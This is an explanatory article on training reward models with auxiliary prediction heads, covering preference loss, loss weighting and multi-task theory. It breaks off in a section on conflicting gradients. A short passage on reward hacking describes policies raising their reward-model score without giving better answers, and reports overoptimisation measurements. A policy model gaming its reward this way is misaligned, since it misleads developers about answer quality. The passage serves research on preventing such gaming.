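# Reward models with auxiliary prediction heads, and whether the auxiliary loss improves preference prediction

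## What does a reward model learn from preference pairs?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to reflect how much people would prefer that answer. Developers of language models train one because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a rater who cannot decide whether an answer deserves a reward of 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently choose between two answers. Each choice yields a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the one the rater preferred.

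Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled this idea up to deep networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Raters compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. One network learned a reward function from the comparisons, and another learned to maximize that reward. Language-model developers adopted the method. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) counts preference training as one of three kinds of training that follow pretraining, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

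Some developers also train the reward model to predict something besides preferences, such as whether the quoted evidence supports the answer. Whether this helps the model predict preferences depends largely on what it already learns from the preference pairs.

### What the score is for

The simpler use is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a language model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, called the "policy", so that its answers score higher, and developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write the objective as the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger λ penalizes drift more heavily.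 Best-of-n selection also shifts the probabilities of the answers, with a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

### From text to a number

To build a reward model, developers take a pretrained language model and remove the final layer, which would normally predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). What remains turns a text into a list of numbers, or features, at every token. The model works from left to right, so only the features at the last token can reflect the whole prompt and answer. The standard recipe, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, uses the output at that token and discards the others. A linear head, which is a small output layer, turns the features into a score:

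r = w · h + b

Here h is the list of features, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The head is much smaller than the network under it. *OR Else* (2026) uses a one-billion-parameter Llama model with 2,048 features, and even a head with an extra hidden layer has only about a million parameters. That experiment froze the language model and trained only the head. More often, training adjusts both, so the features also adapt to the task.

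Another family, generative reward models, produces judgements in words. *RRC* (2026) trained generative and scoring models on the same 40,500 preference examples. The generative models also learned from the annotators' written feedback, while the scoring models learned only from the annotators' choices. An auxiliary head is one way to give a scoring model some of the information that the choices leave out.

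### The Bradley-Terry model and the preference loss

Training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. The preference loss for a pair is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

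loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater picks A. If the rater picks A, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the rater picks B, it is −log 0.269 = 1.313. Equal scores would give a loss of log 2 = 0.693 whichever answer the rater picked, and a correct lead of 3 points would give 0.049. The gradient on the score difference is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.269 here if the rater picks A. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on training.

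The 73% depends on an assumption about how people judge answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one version, in which every answer has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. Raters also make mistakes however large the gap between the two options, so Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

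OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used 33,000 prompts to train a six-billion-parameter reward model. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

### The missing zero point

Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 6.2 and 5.2, but the difference is still 1.0 and the loss is still 0.313. Subtracting 3 from the original scores makes both negative, −1.8 and −2.8, and again gives the same loss. The constant b in the formula for the head cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the preference loss never changes it. Any term that depends only on the prompt also cancels. For any function C(x) of the prompt x, the scores r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) have exactly the same loss on every pair of answers to that prompt.

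Preference pairs alone don't set a zero point for the scores. A response that scores 2 isn't necessarily good, and a tax answer that scores 2 isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 1. The scores aren't calibrated, which would require each value to have a fixed meaning, such as zero marking the border between acceptable and unacceptable responses. Developers often shift the scores after training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI set the average score of its labelers' own demonstrations to zero. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the average reward of the starting policy to zero. Applying the same shift to every prompt can't remove an offset that varies from prompt to prompt.

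The term C(x) doesn't affect how a reward model ranks answers to the same prompt. Best-of-n compares only such answers, so C(x) cancels out. In reinforcement learning, C(x) adds the same bonus to every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't favor one answer over another. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly to pick good ones.

Learning from preference pairs causes problems when someone needs an absolute judgement of an answer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that best-of-n can return the least bad of n bad answers with no sign that anything is wrong. In their experiments, the number of such failures more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32. The same problem affects combinations of reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its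 own offset C(x), so they added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a similar centring term to stop several reward heads on one network from drifting apart.

Pairs also don't record why the rater chose an answer. A rater may prefer an answer because it is correct, polite or longer, and the label is the same in each case. The network has to infer from many pairs what the preferred answers have in common, and two networks can learn different features. Eisenstein and colleagues trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds picked different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time.

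### Measuring a reward model

The accuracy in that experiment is preference accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. It depends only on the order of the scores, so the missing zero point does not affect it. Guessing gives 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is often well below 100% because raters disagree. OpenAI's training labelers, for example, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on some older preference test sets at between 60 and 70%.

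The benchmark RewardBench tries to avoid this problem by using pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that people can check, such as a bug in the code or a wrong fact. Its core set has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four sections: chat (358), hard chat (456), safety (740) and reasoning (1,431). A model gets a pair right if it gives the chosen answer a higher score. The best model in the original paper scored 89.0 overall but only 76.8 on hard chat.

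*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. In most of it, a model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Scores fell by about 20 points on average, and the best model in the paper's table reached 84.1.

In most comparisons, reward models differ by a few points of accuracy, so the size of the test set matters. On 1,000 pairs, a model with a true accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a one-point gain is weak evidence by itself. The clearest way to measure what an auxiliary loss contributes is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest fixed. Here, that means training the same network on the same pairs with and without the auxiliary loss.

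A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its performance in best-of-n selection better than in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection on tasks in mathematics, coding, factual recall and general chat, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and results. They also trained policies against 17 reward models, and the decent-to-good ones, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, produced policies of similar quality. Some high-scoring reward models did badly when they came from a different base model than the policy. They consider accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning.

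Part of the difficulty is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward-model score without giving answers that are better by an independent measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as optimisation that shifts probability towards outputs with a high proxy reward and a lower true one. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. In reward hacking, the policy does get better at earning the score, but the score is an imperfect target. This typically produces wordy, confident, unhelpful answers.

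Gao and colleagues measured the effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against those. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β), after which more selection lowers the gold score. More training pairs gave better gold scores and less hacking, though with fewer than about 2,000 pairs the reward models barely beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much divergence to allow for a given number of comparisons.

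### Adding an auxiliary target

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's labelers ranked answers and also made yes-or-no judgements about each one, including whether it contained a hallucination (an invented fact) and whether it gave harmful advice. The InstructGPT preference loss doesn't use these judgements. A developer could train the reward model to predict the hallucination label as an auxiliary target, alongside the preference. DeepMind did something similar for GopherCite, a system that backs its answers with quotations. GopherCite's reward model also learned to predict whether an answer was both plausible and supported by its quotation.

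The auxiliary loss penalises the model for predicting such a label wrongly. It is usually binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, and it can be computed from a single answer. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn only from correct-or-incorrect labels on single answers. With an auxiliary target, training minimises the preference loss plus the auxiliary loss times a loss weight. Developers can attach the target in either of two places.

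One design gives the target a separate head. The heads share the network beneath them but have their own weights, so the hallucination head can output a high probability whatever score the reward head outputs. The auxiliary loss can then affect the reward only by changing the shared features. If the developer freezes the language model, as in *OR Else*, and trains two heads with no parameters in common, the extra label has no effect on the reward. A separate head also doesn't give the reward a zero point, because the constant b in the reward head still cancels.

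The other design puts a second loss on the reward score itself, for instance by treating σ(r) as the probability that the answer is free of invented facts. This sets the zero point of the score. If A is clean and B contains an invented fact, the earlier scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give auxiliary losses of 0.263 for A and 0.798 for B, a total of 1.061. Lowering both scores by 0.7, to 0.5 and −0.5, reduces the total to 0.948, the minimum for any common shift, and leaves the preference loss at 0.313. Zero now lies between the clean answer and the faulty one. But a single score has to fit two kinds of label, and when a rater prefers the answer with the invented fact, the two losses push the scores in opposite directions.

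## How should the two losses be weighted and averaged?

The loss weight sets how hard the auxiliary target pulls on the features that the reward head uses. A published weight is hard to interpret by itself, because a weight of 1 means different things depending on how the training code averages each loss. The total loss is

L = L_pref + k · L_aux

where k is the loss weight. Suppose the auxiliary target has its own head. Write θ for the parameters of the shared network, w for the weights of the reward head and u for those of the auxiliary head. The gradients are then

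- reward head: ∂L/∂w = ∂L_pref/∂w
- auxiliary head: ∂L/∂u = k · ∂L_aux/∂u
- shared network: ∂L/∂θ = ∂L_pref/∂θ + k · ∂L_aux/∂θ

To see how the two gradients combine in the shared network, take the features h of the preferred answer in one pair. Let q be the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, p the auxiliary head's probability of "yes", and t the binary label (1 for yes, 0 for no). The gradient with respect to h is

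−(1 − q) · w + k · (p − t) · u

In the earlier example q was 0.731, and an untrained auxiliary head gives p = 0.5. With a "yes" label and k = 1, the gradient is −0.269w − 0.5u, so training pushes the features towards both w and u. The relative strength of the two pushes depends on how wrong each prediction is and how large each head's weights are, as well as on the loss weight k.

### Sum or average

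GopherCite's developers averaged the two losses instead of adding them. The average is half the sum, so it halves every gradient without changing the balance between the two targets. Whether this halving matters depends on the optimiser.

In plain gradient descent, each step is the learning rate times the gradient, so halving the loss is the same as halving the learning rate. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) shows that a weight on a single task likewise acts as a learning rate for that task. If an ablation compares a baseline trained on L_pref with a model trained on the average of the two losses, the second model's reward head learns at half the rate, which may explain any difference in accuracy.

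The effects of clipping and weight decay also depend on the scale of the loss. Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. With a limit of 1, a summed gradient of length 1.6 shrinks to 1.0, while the averaged gradient, of length 0.8, is unchanged. The averaged version's steps are therefore 80% as long as the summed version's, rather than half as long. Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero by a small fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent, halving the losses makes that pull twice as strong relative to the loss gradient.

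Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, removes most of the effect of scaling the whole loss. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Halving the loss halves both the numerator and the denominator, so the step stays almost the same. Adam also adds a small constant to the denominator, often 10⁻⁸, which changes the step noticeably only when gradients are about that size. The common variant AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so halving the loss doesn't change the strength of the decay relative to the gradient step.

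Elich and colleagues apply the same argument to k. The auxiliary head receives gradients from only one loss, so under Adam a constant k cancels there as well. In the shared network, Adam squares the sum of the two gradients, so k does not cancel. k therefore changes which target has priority in the shared features, but has little direct effect on how fast the auxiliary head learns. They checked this on a small two-task network by scaling one loss up and the other down. When they gave each task its own Adam optimiser, the scaling had no effect anywhere in the network.

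### What the average runs over

A preference pair has one preference label but two answers, each of which may have a binary label. If the code sums both answers' auxiliary losses and averages over pairs, the auxiliary loss gets twice the weight it would get if averaged over answers.

Rankings make the difference larger. In a plain average over pairs, a prompt with nine ranked answers counts six times as much as a prompt with four. The usual fix, described by Lambert, is to average the comparisons from each prompt first. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI put 64 prompts in each batch, which gave up to 2,304 comparisons but at most 576 answers. When a prompt has nine ranked answers, code that computes the auxiliary loss pair by pair would count each answer eight times, once for every pair it appears in.

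Annotators often give the binary label to only some answers. The code has to leave the unlabelled answers out of the auxiliary loss, because treating a blank as "no" would train the model on false labels. The developer can then divide the summed loss by the number of all answers or by the number of labelled ones. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, took the second approach with images, averaging only over labelled pixels.

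Consider a batch of 8 pairs in which 6 of the 16 answers have the binary label, with the auxiliary loss weighted by k = 1. Each preference label has a weight of 1/8 = 0.125 in the total loss. Dividing the summed auxiliary loss by all 16 answers gives each binary label a weight of 1/16 = 0.0625, half that of a preference label. Dividing by only the 6 labelled answers gives each binary label a weight of 1/6 ≈ 0.167, a third more than a preference label. A developer who switches from dividing by 6 to dividing by 16 therefore has to raise k from 1 to 2.67 to get the same loss on this batch.

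The match holds only for batches with exactly 6 labels:

| Labelled answers in the batch | One label, dividing by 16 | All labels, dividing by 16 | One label, dividing by labelled answers | All labels, dividing by labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.063 | 0.375 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.063 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 1 |

Dividing the auxiliary loss by the number of labelled answers lets a lone label count as much as all eight preference pairs together. Splitting a batch across processors can unintentionally have a similar effect. If one processor holds five of six labels and another holds the sixth, averaging within each processor and then across the two gives the sixth label a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.1 each. When labels are sparse, dividing by a fixed number is safer, and a larger k can make up for the lost weight.

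Developers must also decide how to weight rare labels. If 5% of answers contain an invented fact, a head that predicts 5% for every answer, regardless of the text, has a loss of about 0.199, compared with 0.693 for always predicting 50%. Developers often correct for this by giving each rare label more weight. Suppose 1 of the 6 labels is "yes" and the developer counts it five times, so the weights add up to 10. Dividing the weighted sum of the losses by 10 gives the rare label a weight of 0.5 and each common one 0.1, while dividing by 6 raises the auxiliary loss's total weight from 1 to 1.67. The correction also distorts the predicted probabilities. Across a dataset with one "yes" in six, a head that gives every answer the same probability would learn to predict 50% instead of 17%. This matters if someone reads the output as a probability, but hardly matters if the developer discards the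 head after training.

### Why equal weights don't mean equal influence

Both losses start near 0.693 because untrained heads predict probabilities close to 50%, but they diverge during training. If 73% of people would prefer the same answer in each pair, even a perfect model has an expected preference loss of −(0.73 log 0.73 + 0.27 log 0.27) = 0.58. This minimum is lower if 73% is instead the rate at which two raters agree, which is how OpenAI measured its 72.6%. Two raters agree that often when about 84% of people prefer the same answer, which gives a minimum of about 0.45. An easy binary label has a minimum loss near zero, so its loss may fall to 0.05 or less.

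The gradients follow the same pattern. A model at the 0.58 floor gives the majority choice a probability of 0.73. Its error, the term 1 − q above, is 0.27 when the rater agrees with the majority and 0.73 otherwise, or 0.39 on average. For a binary auxiliary label with a loss of 0.05, the error is about 0.05. With k = 1 and heads of similar size, a preference label therefore produces a gradient on the features about eight times as large late in training, though much of it is noise that averages out over many pairs. An easy auxiliary target mostly influences the features early in training.

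*Multi Task Denoiser Training for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) reports the same fading in another field, where tasks with small losses stopped contributing early on and did worse than when trained alone. One of its remedies was to weight each task by the inverse of its loss in an earlier run.

A loss's size can be a poor guide to its influence. In *D2ML*, Nigam, Amara and colleagues (2026) trained one network on three kinds of drug-screening data. With equal weights, the largest task made up 82.2% of the training loss but only 14.5% of the summed gradient norms (lengths) in the shared network. Someone going by the loss curves would have lowered the weight of a task that already had little effect. Measuring each loss's gradient in the shared network is a more direct check of its influence.

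### Setting the weights automatically

Uncertainty weighting, the method of Kendall and colleagues, learns the weights along with the network. It treats each task as having its own level of noise, σ. For a classification task, the model divides its raw outputs by σ² before turning them into probabilities, so a large σ gives less confident predictions. After a simplifying approximation, the total for two classification losses is

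L = L₁/σ₁² + L₂/σ₂² + log σ₁ + log σ₂

A noisy task gets a large σ and a small weight. The logarithms keep the model from making every σ huge, which would push both weights toward zero. For a fixed loss L₁, setting the derivative with respect to σ₁ to zero gives σ₁² = 2L₁, so the best weight is 1/(2L₁).

This method gives more weight to whichever target is easier to predict, which is awkward for a reward model when that is the auxiliary target, because the developer cares more about preferences. Both weights start at 0.72. Once the preference loss is 0.58 and the auxiliary loss is 0.05, the weights are 0.86 and 10, so the auxiliary target counts almost twelve times as much per unit of loss. Halving the auxiliary loss from 0.02 to 0.01 would improve the objective as much as halving the preference loss from 0.58 to 0.29, but the preference loss can't fall that far because the labels are noisy.

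Kendall and colleagues tested learned weights on street scenes, using one network to classify pixels, separate individual objects and estimate depth. Pixel classification scored 59.4% when a network was trained for that task alone, 50.1% with equal weights on all three tasks, 62.8% with weights from a grid search and 63.4% with learned weights. Weights from a grid search were therefore enough for most of the gain over equal weights. The three losses also had different units, which is where learning the weights helps most. *TRACE* (2026) still uses the method for heart recordings, where one loss is between 0.02 and 0.05 and the other between 4 and 8. A preference loss and a binary cross-entropy, however, start out on the same scale.

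GradNorm looks at gradients instead of losses. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, measure the length of each task's weighted gradient, usually at the last shared layer. They also divide each task's current loss by its starting loss to see how much it has left to learn. The target length for task i is

average gradient length × (rᵢ)^a

where rᵢ is the task's remaining fraction of loss divided by the average fraction over all tasks, and a is a number the developer chooses. After each step the method nudges the weights towards these targets and rescales them to a constant sum. With a = 0 it aims for equal gradients. A larger a gives more to the tasks that are learning slowly.

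On the same reward model, GradNorm would do the opposite of uncertainty weighting. The preference loss is still at 84% of its starting value, while the auxiliary loss is at 7%. With a = 1.5, the setting Chen and colleagues used on indoor scenes, the preference gradient should be about 40 times as long as the auxiliary one. This protects the main target, but GradNorm treats the small drop in the preference loss as slow learning, when the loss may already be as low as it can go. Weighting noisy labels more heavily also risks overfitting.

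In the indoor-scene experiment, GradNorm reduced the segmentation error from 70.1 with equal weights to 67.8, and also improved depth and surface orientation. Chen and colleagues also trained a network with fixed weights derived from GradNorm. Its segmentation error was 67.5, and it did slightly better than GradNorm on surface orientation and slightly worse on depth. Changing the weights during training seems to have added little once the fixed weights were good.

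### Does a tuned fixed weight do as well?

Two large comparisons in 2022 found that fixed loss weights usually work as well as specialised multi-task methods. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate from English into two languages. For each pair of target languages, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine fixed weightings and six learning rates, and plotted the best trade-offs between the two languages. They compared these with GradNorm and four other specialised methods, using the same batch size and number of steps. On English to French and Chinese, the results of every specialised method fell on the fixed-weight trade-off curve, and in most runs the method's weights barely changed.

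The pairing of French with Romanian is closer to a reward model with few binary labels, since French had 67 times as many examples as Romanian. Fixed weights near 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best held-out results in both languages. The specialised methods settled near equal weights and did clearly worse.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, trained with a plain sum of the task losses and no tuned weights. They added standard regularisation, such as dropout and weight decay, and tested this setup on three image benchmarks and simulated robot control. No specialised method consistently beat the sum. One of them, PCGrad, removes conflicting parts of the tasks' gradients and took about 35 times as long as the sum per pass through a dataset of faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes.

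The two papers differ on how much the weights matter. On street scenes where one loss was about ten times the other, Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough, while Xin and colleagues got most of their best models by giving the larger loss a weight below 0.2. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, agree with Xin and colleagues on harder problems. They measured the average percentage change in performance relative to networks trained on one task each. On 11 molecular properties, the change was −135.7% for the plain sum, −53.62% for the best specialised method and −53.66% for fixed weights. But they took those fixed weights from a run of a specialised method, so choosing them still required running that method. Uncertainty weighting did worse than the plain sum in their smallest test, at −13.7% against −9.0%.

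*AutoScale* (2025) also describes finding good fixed weights efficiently as the main open problem. This problem is much smaller for a reward model with one auxiliary target, which has only one ratio to search. A bigger gap in the evidence is that every task in these experiments is a goal in itself. Gama and Grassi state that they did not study auxiliary tasks. A reward model's developer can accept poor auxiliary predictions if preference prediction improves, which is a reason to tune k directly rather than aim for balance.

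### Choosing the weight and the stopping point

Preference accuracy on held-out pairs is the natural measure for tuning. The total loss is a bad substitute. Suppose the preference loss rises from 0.59 to 0.61 between two checkpoints while the auxiliary loss falls from 0.20 to 0.10. With k = 1, the total falls from 0.79 to 0.71, even though the model has become worse at predicting preferences. Totals also can't be compared between runs with different values of k.

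A simple search might try k = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, choosing the stopping point separately for each. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT reward model for a single pass over the data because it quickly overfitted with more. Predictions of an auxiliary target with few labels may still be improving after one pass, but the stopping point should be chosen by preference accuracy. The final comparison then uses a test set that was not used to choose k or the checkpoint.

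Skipping that last step can produce an apparent gain when there is no real one. If five models all have a true accuracy of 75% and their errors on 1,000 validation pairs are independent, the highest of their scores will be about 1.6 points above 75% on average. Models tested on the same pairs make overlapping errors, so the real bias is smaller, but gains in this field are often of that size. On the faces dataset, Xin and colleagues' fixed-weight model had an error of 8.73% on the validation data and 9.23% on the test data.

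Even with a clean test set, the comparison is unfair if only one model was carefully tuned. A developer who tries five values of k for the auxiliary model but trains the baseline once, with default settings, has five chances to get a good auxiliary result and only one to get a good baseline. Repeating the final runs with new random seeds won't reveal the problem. When Xin and colleagues simulated searches over three learning rates, the choice of rates changed the results six to seven times as much as the random seed did. The baseline, with k = 0, needs the same number of trials as the auxiliary model, varying its learning rate, regularisation and stopping point. In their drug-screening work, Nigam and colleagues gave every model 40 trials, then retrained each selected neural network from five random starts.

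## Why could a second target help, and why could it hurt?

A fair ablation can show that an auxiliary loss changed preference accuracy, but not why. Each of the three main arguments for expecting a gain holds only for certain kinds of label.

### More information per answer

A rater's choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. If 16% of people disagree with the majority, a single choice gives only 0.37 bits about which answer most people prefer. The rater has already read both answers and can also give each one a yes-or-no label, which can provide as many as two more bits in total.

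The real amount of information is usually smaller. For example, a label that is "yes" for 5% of answers carries only 0.29 bits. The information also has to be relevant to preferences, so a new and accurate label for whether the answer contains the letter q would not help.

Gardner, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra labels on the same examples help networks predict the energies of molecules, in *Understanding multi-fidelity training of machine-learned force-fields*. Accurate energies take a lot of computation, so they first trained the networks on easier-to-compute approximate labels for the same molecules. Approximate energies gave no improvement over training on the accurate energies alone. Approximate forces, which supply three numbers per atom, helped substantially, and forces and energies together cut the error by up to 65%. By analogy, a label for a specific property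 of an answer is more likely to help than a second overall rating.

### Features that preferences teach slowly

A quickly learned feature can stop a network from learning others. Once the network classifies an example correctly using that feature, the example's gradient shrinks, leaving little signal for learning the rest. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows this with a two-feature toy problem.

Suppose raters like both long answers and well-supported ones, and length is easier to learn. Once length alone gives the preferred answer a lead of 3 points, the error 1 − q has fallen from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.047. The preference loss on that pair then trains the network to detect support only about a tenth as strongly as it did at first. An auxiliary head that predicts support still makes large errors, so its gradient keeps training the network to detect it.

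A second target won't correct a reward model's reliance on length if length also predicts the auxiliary label, because the auxiliary head can then use the same shortcut. The preference data must also contain some pairs in which length predicts the wrong response. Only the preference loss trains the reward head, and without such pairs, using the feature learned from the auxiliary task would do little to reduce that loss. A few pairs may be enough, since putting weight on an existing feature should take less data than learning a new one.

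### Less room to fit noise

A large network can memorise raters' mistakes. A second target may limit this, because the shared features have to work for both predictions. In the chemistry experiments, a network trained only on accurate energies had a training error of 0.24 millielectronvolts per atom. Adding a second head for the approximate labels raised the training error to 1.06, but the error on new molecules fell by 55%. The force labels also added new information, so fitting less noise doesn't explain the whole gain.

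The limit matters only if the network lacks the capacity to treat the targets separately. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) proves this for linear models. If the shared layer has at least as many dimensions as there are tasks, the best joint solution can be the same as training each task alone, with no transfer between them. A layer with 2,048 features easily meets that condition for two heads. In a large language model, any benefit would have to come from the second target influencing which features the network learns before training stops.

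### An illustration with one number

All three arguments assume that the auxiliary label points in roughly the right direction. The following one-parameter example is only an illustration, but it shows how wrong the label can be and still help.

Suppose the reward model has to learn a single number, the points of score that a supporting quotation is worth. Preference pairs give an unbiased estimate with variance v1. Independent auxiliary data give an estimate with variance v2 and bias b, an error that remains however many labels there are. Such a bias could arise if annotators mark a quotation as supporting whenever it is on topic, while raters want it to prove the claim. If the combined estimate gives weight w to the auxiliary data and 1 − w to the preferences, its expected squared error is

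E(w) = (1 − w)² · v1 + w² · (v2 + b²)

Preferences alone have an error of v1. Equal averaging, with w = 1/2, has an error of (v1 + v2 + b²)/4, which is lower only if

v2 + b² < 3 · v1

For pairs that differ only in the quotation and divide raters almost evenly, n pairs give a variance of about 4/n. Take v2 = 0.01 and b = 0.2, so that v2 + b² = 0.05:

| Preference pairs | Error, preferences alone | Error, equal average | Best w | Error at best w |
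|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0400 | 0.0225 | 0.44 | 0.0222 |
| 240 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| 1,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0135 | 0.07 | 0.0037 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0126 | 0.008 | 0.0004 |

Equal averaging with the biased label cuts the error by 44% at 100 pairs but makes it more than 30 times as large at 10,000. Collecting more auxiliary labels barely helps because the bias remains. Even with v2 = 0, the break-even point moves only from 240 pairs to 300.

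The best weight comes from setting the derivative of E(w) to zero:

w = v1 / (v1 + v2 + b²)

The error is then v1(v2 + b²)/(v1 + v2 + b²), which is always below v1. With the right weight even a badly biased label does no harm, although at 10,000 pairs it removes less than 1% of the error. (This w is a share of the final estimate. It isn't the loss weight k, though raising k would raise it.)

*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general formula that allows for correlated errors. Errors are likely to be correlated when the same rater supplies both labels, since one misreading can make both wrong. If c is the covariance of the two estimates, the best weight is (v1 − c)/(v1 + v2 + b² − 2c). In the 100-pair example, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the gain from 44% to 32%.

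The harder problem is that the bias, b, is unknown. It can be estimated from the gap between the two estimates, but that gap has variance v1 + v2, so the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the original number. Oberst and colleagues point out that, for a single parameter, no way of choosing the weight from the data beats the unbiased estimate at every level of bias. In one of their simulations, most methods did worst when the bias was three to five standard errors, large enough to hurt but still hard to detect. But *Data enriched linear regression* (2013) shows that for models with at least five parameters, under Gaussian assumptions, a weight chosen from the data can reliably beat the small clean sample in total error, though not necessarily on every parameter. A reward model's developer does something similar by tuning k on held-out preference pairs.

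A separate head can correct some mismatches because it can rescale a shared feature or flip its sign, so a "harmful advice" label can be useful even though raters dislike what it marks. In the example, b represents the mismatches the head can't correct, such as when the shared features detect quotations on the topic but raters want proof.

Other theoretical work finds a similar pattern. *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (2021) finds that fixing some of a simple classifier's parameters at values learned on another task helps when the target task has few examples and hurts when it has many. *When to Transfer* (2025) finds the largest gains when the target labels are noisy, the source labels are clean and the tasks are closely aligned. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a more favorable result, a theorem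 in which joint training lowers the error of both heads in the large-data limit.

### Labels that already decide the preference

A label can also be too close to the preference. Suppose raters must prefer a supported answer to an unsupported one, a rule much like the one DeepMind gave GopherCite's raters. If only one answer in a pair is supported, the preference already shows which one. The labels then add nothing about the pair's order, but they do identify support as the reason for it, which may help on new prompts.

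If both answers are supported, or neither is, the labels don't rank them but do give information about each answer on its own. When both quotations are fabricated, the preference loss still raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, and the network may learn to reward the winner's fabricated quotation. The two "no" labels counteract this by marking both answers as unsupported.

To put numbers on this, suppose half of all answers are supported, independently of one another, and raters choose at random when the labels match. The two labels carry 2 bits:

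- 1 bit for whether they match
- 0.5 bits, on average, for which answer is supported when they differ
- 0.5 bits, on average, for whether both are good or both bad when they match

When the labels are known to differ, the preference already provides the 0.5 bits that identify the supported answer. The other 1.5 bits are new, but they don't indicate which answer in the pair is preferred. They can improve preference accuracy only by helping the network recognise support in other pairs.

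Overlap between the labels has an advantage when the network is small. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, treats the shared features as a channel that can carry at most C bits about the input. For two targets the bound is

I(features; preference) + I(features; auxiliary) ≤ C + I(preference; auxiliary)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. Related labels raise the ceiling because the same feature can serve both, while unrelated labels have to share the capacity. A near-copy of the preference is therefore cheap to learn but adds little, and an unrelated label takes up room for nothing. The most promising label is one that is related to the preference without being implied by it.

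### When the gradients disagree

Negative transfer can also be seen in individual training steps. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative. A small gradient descent step on one loss then raises the other.

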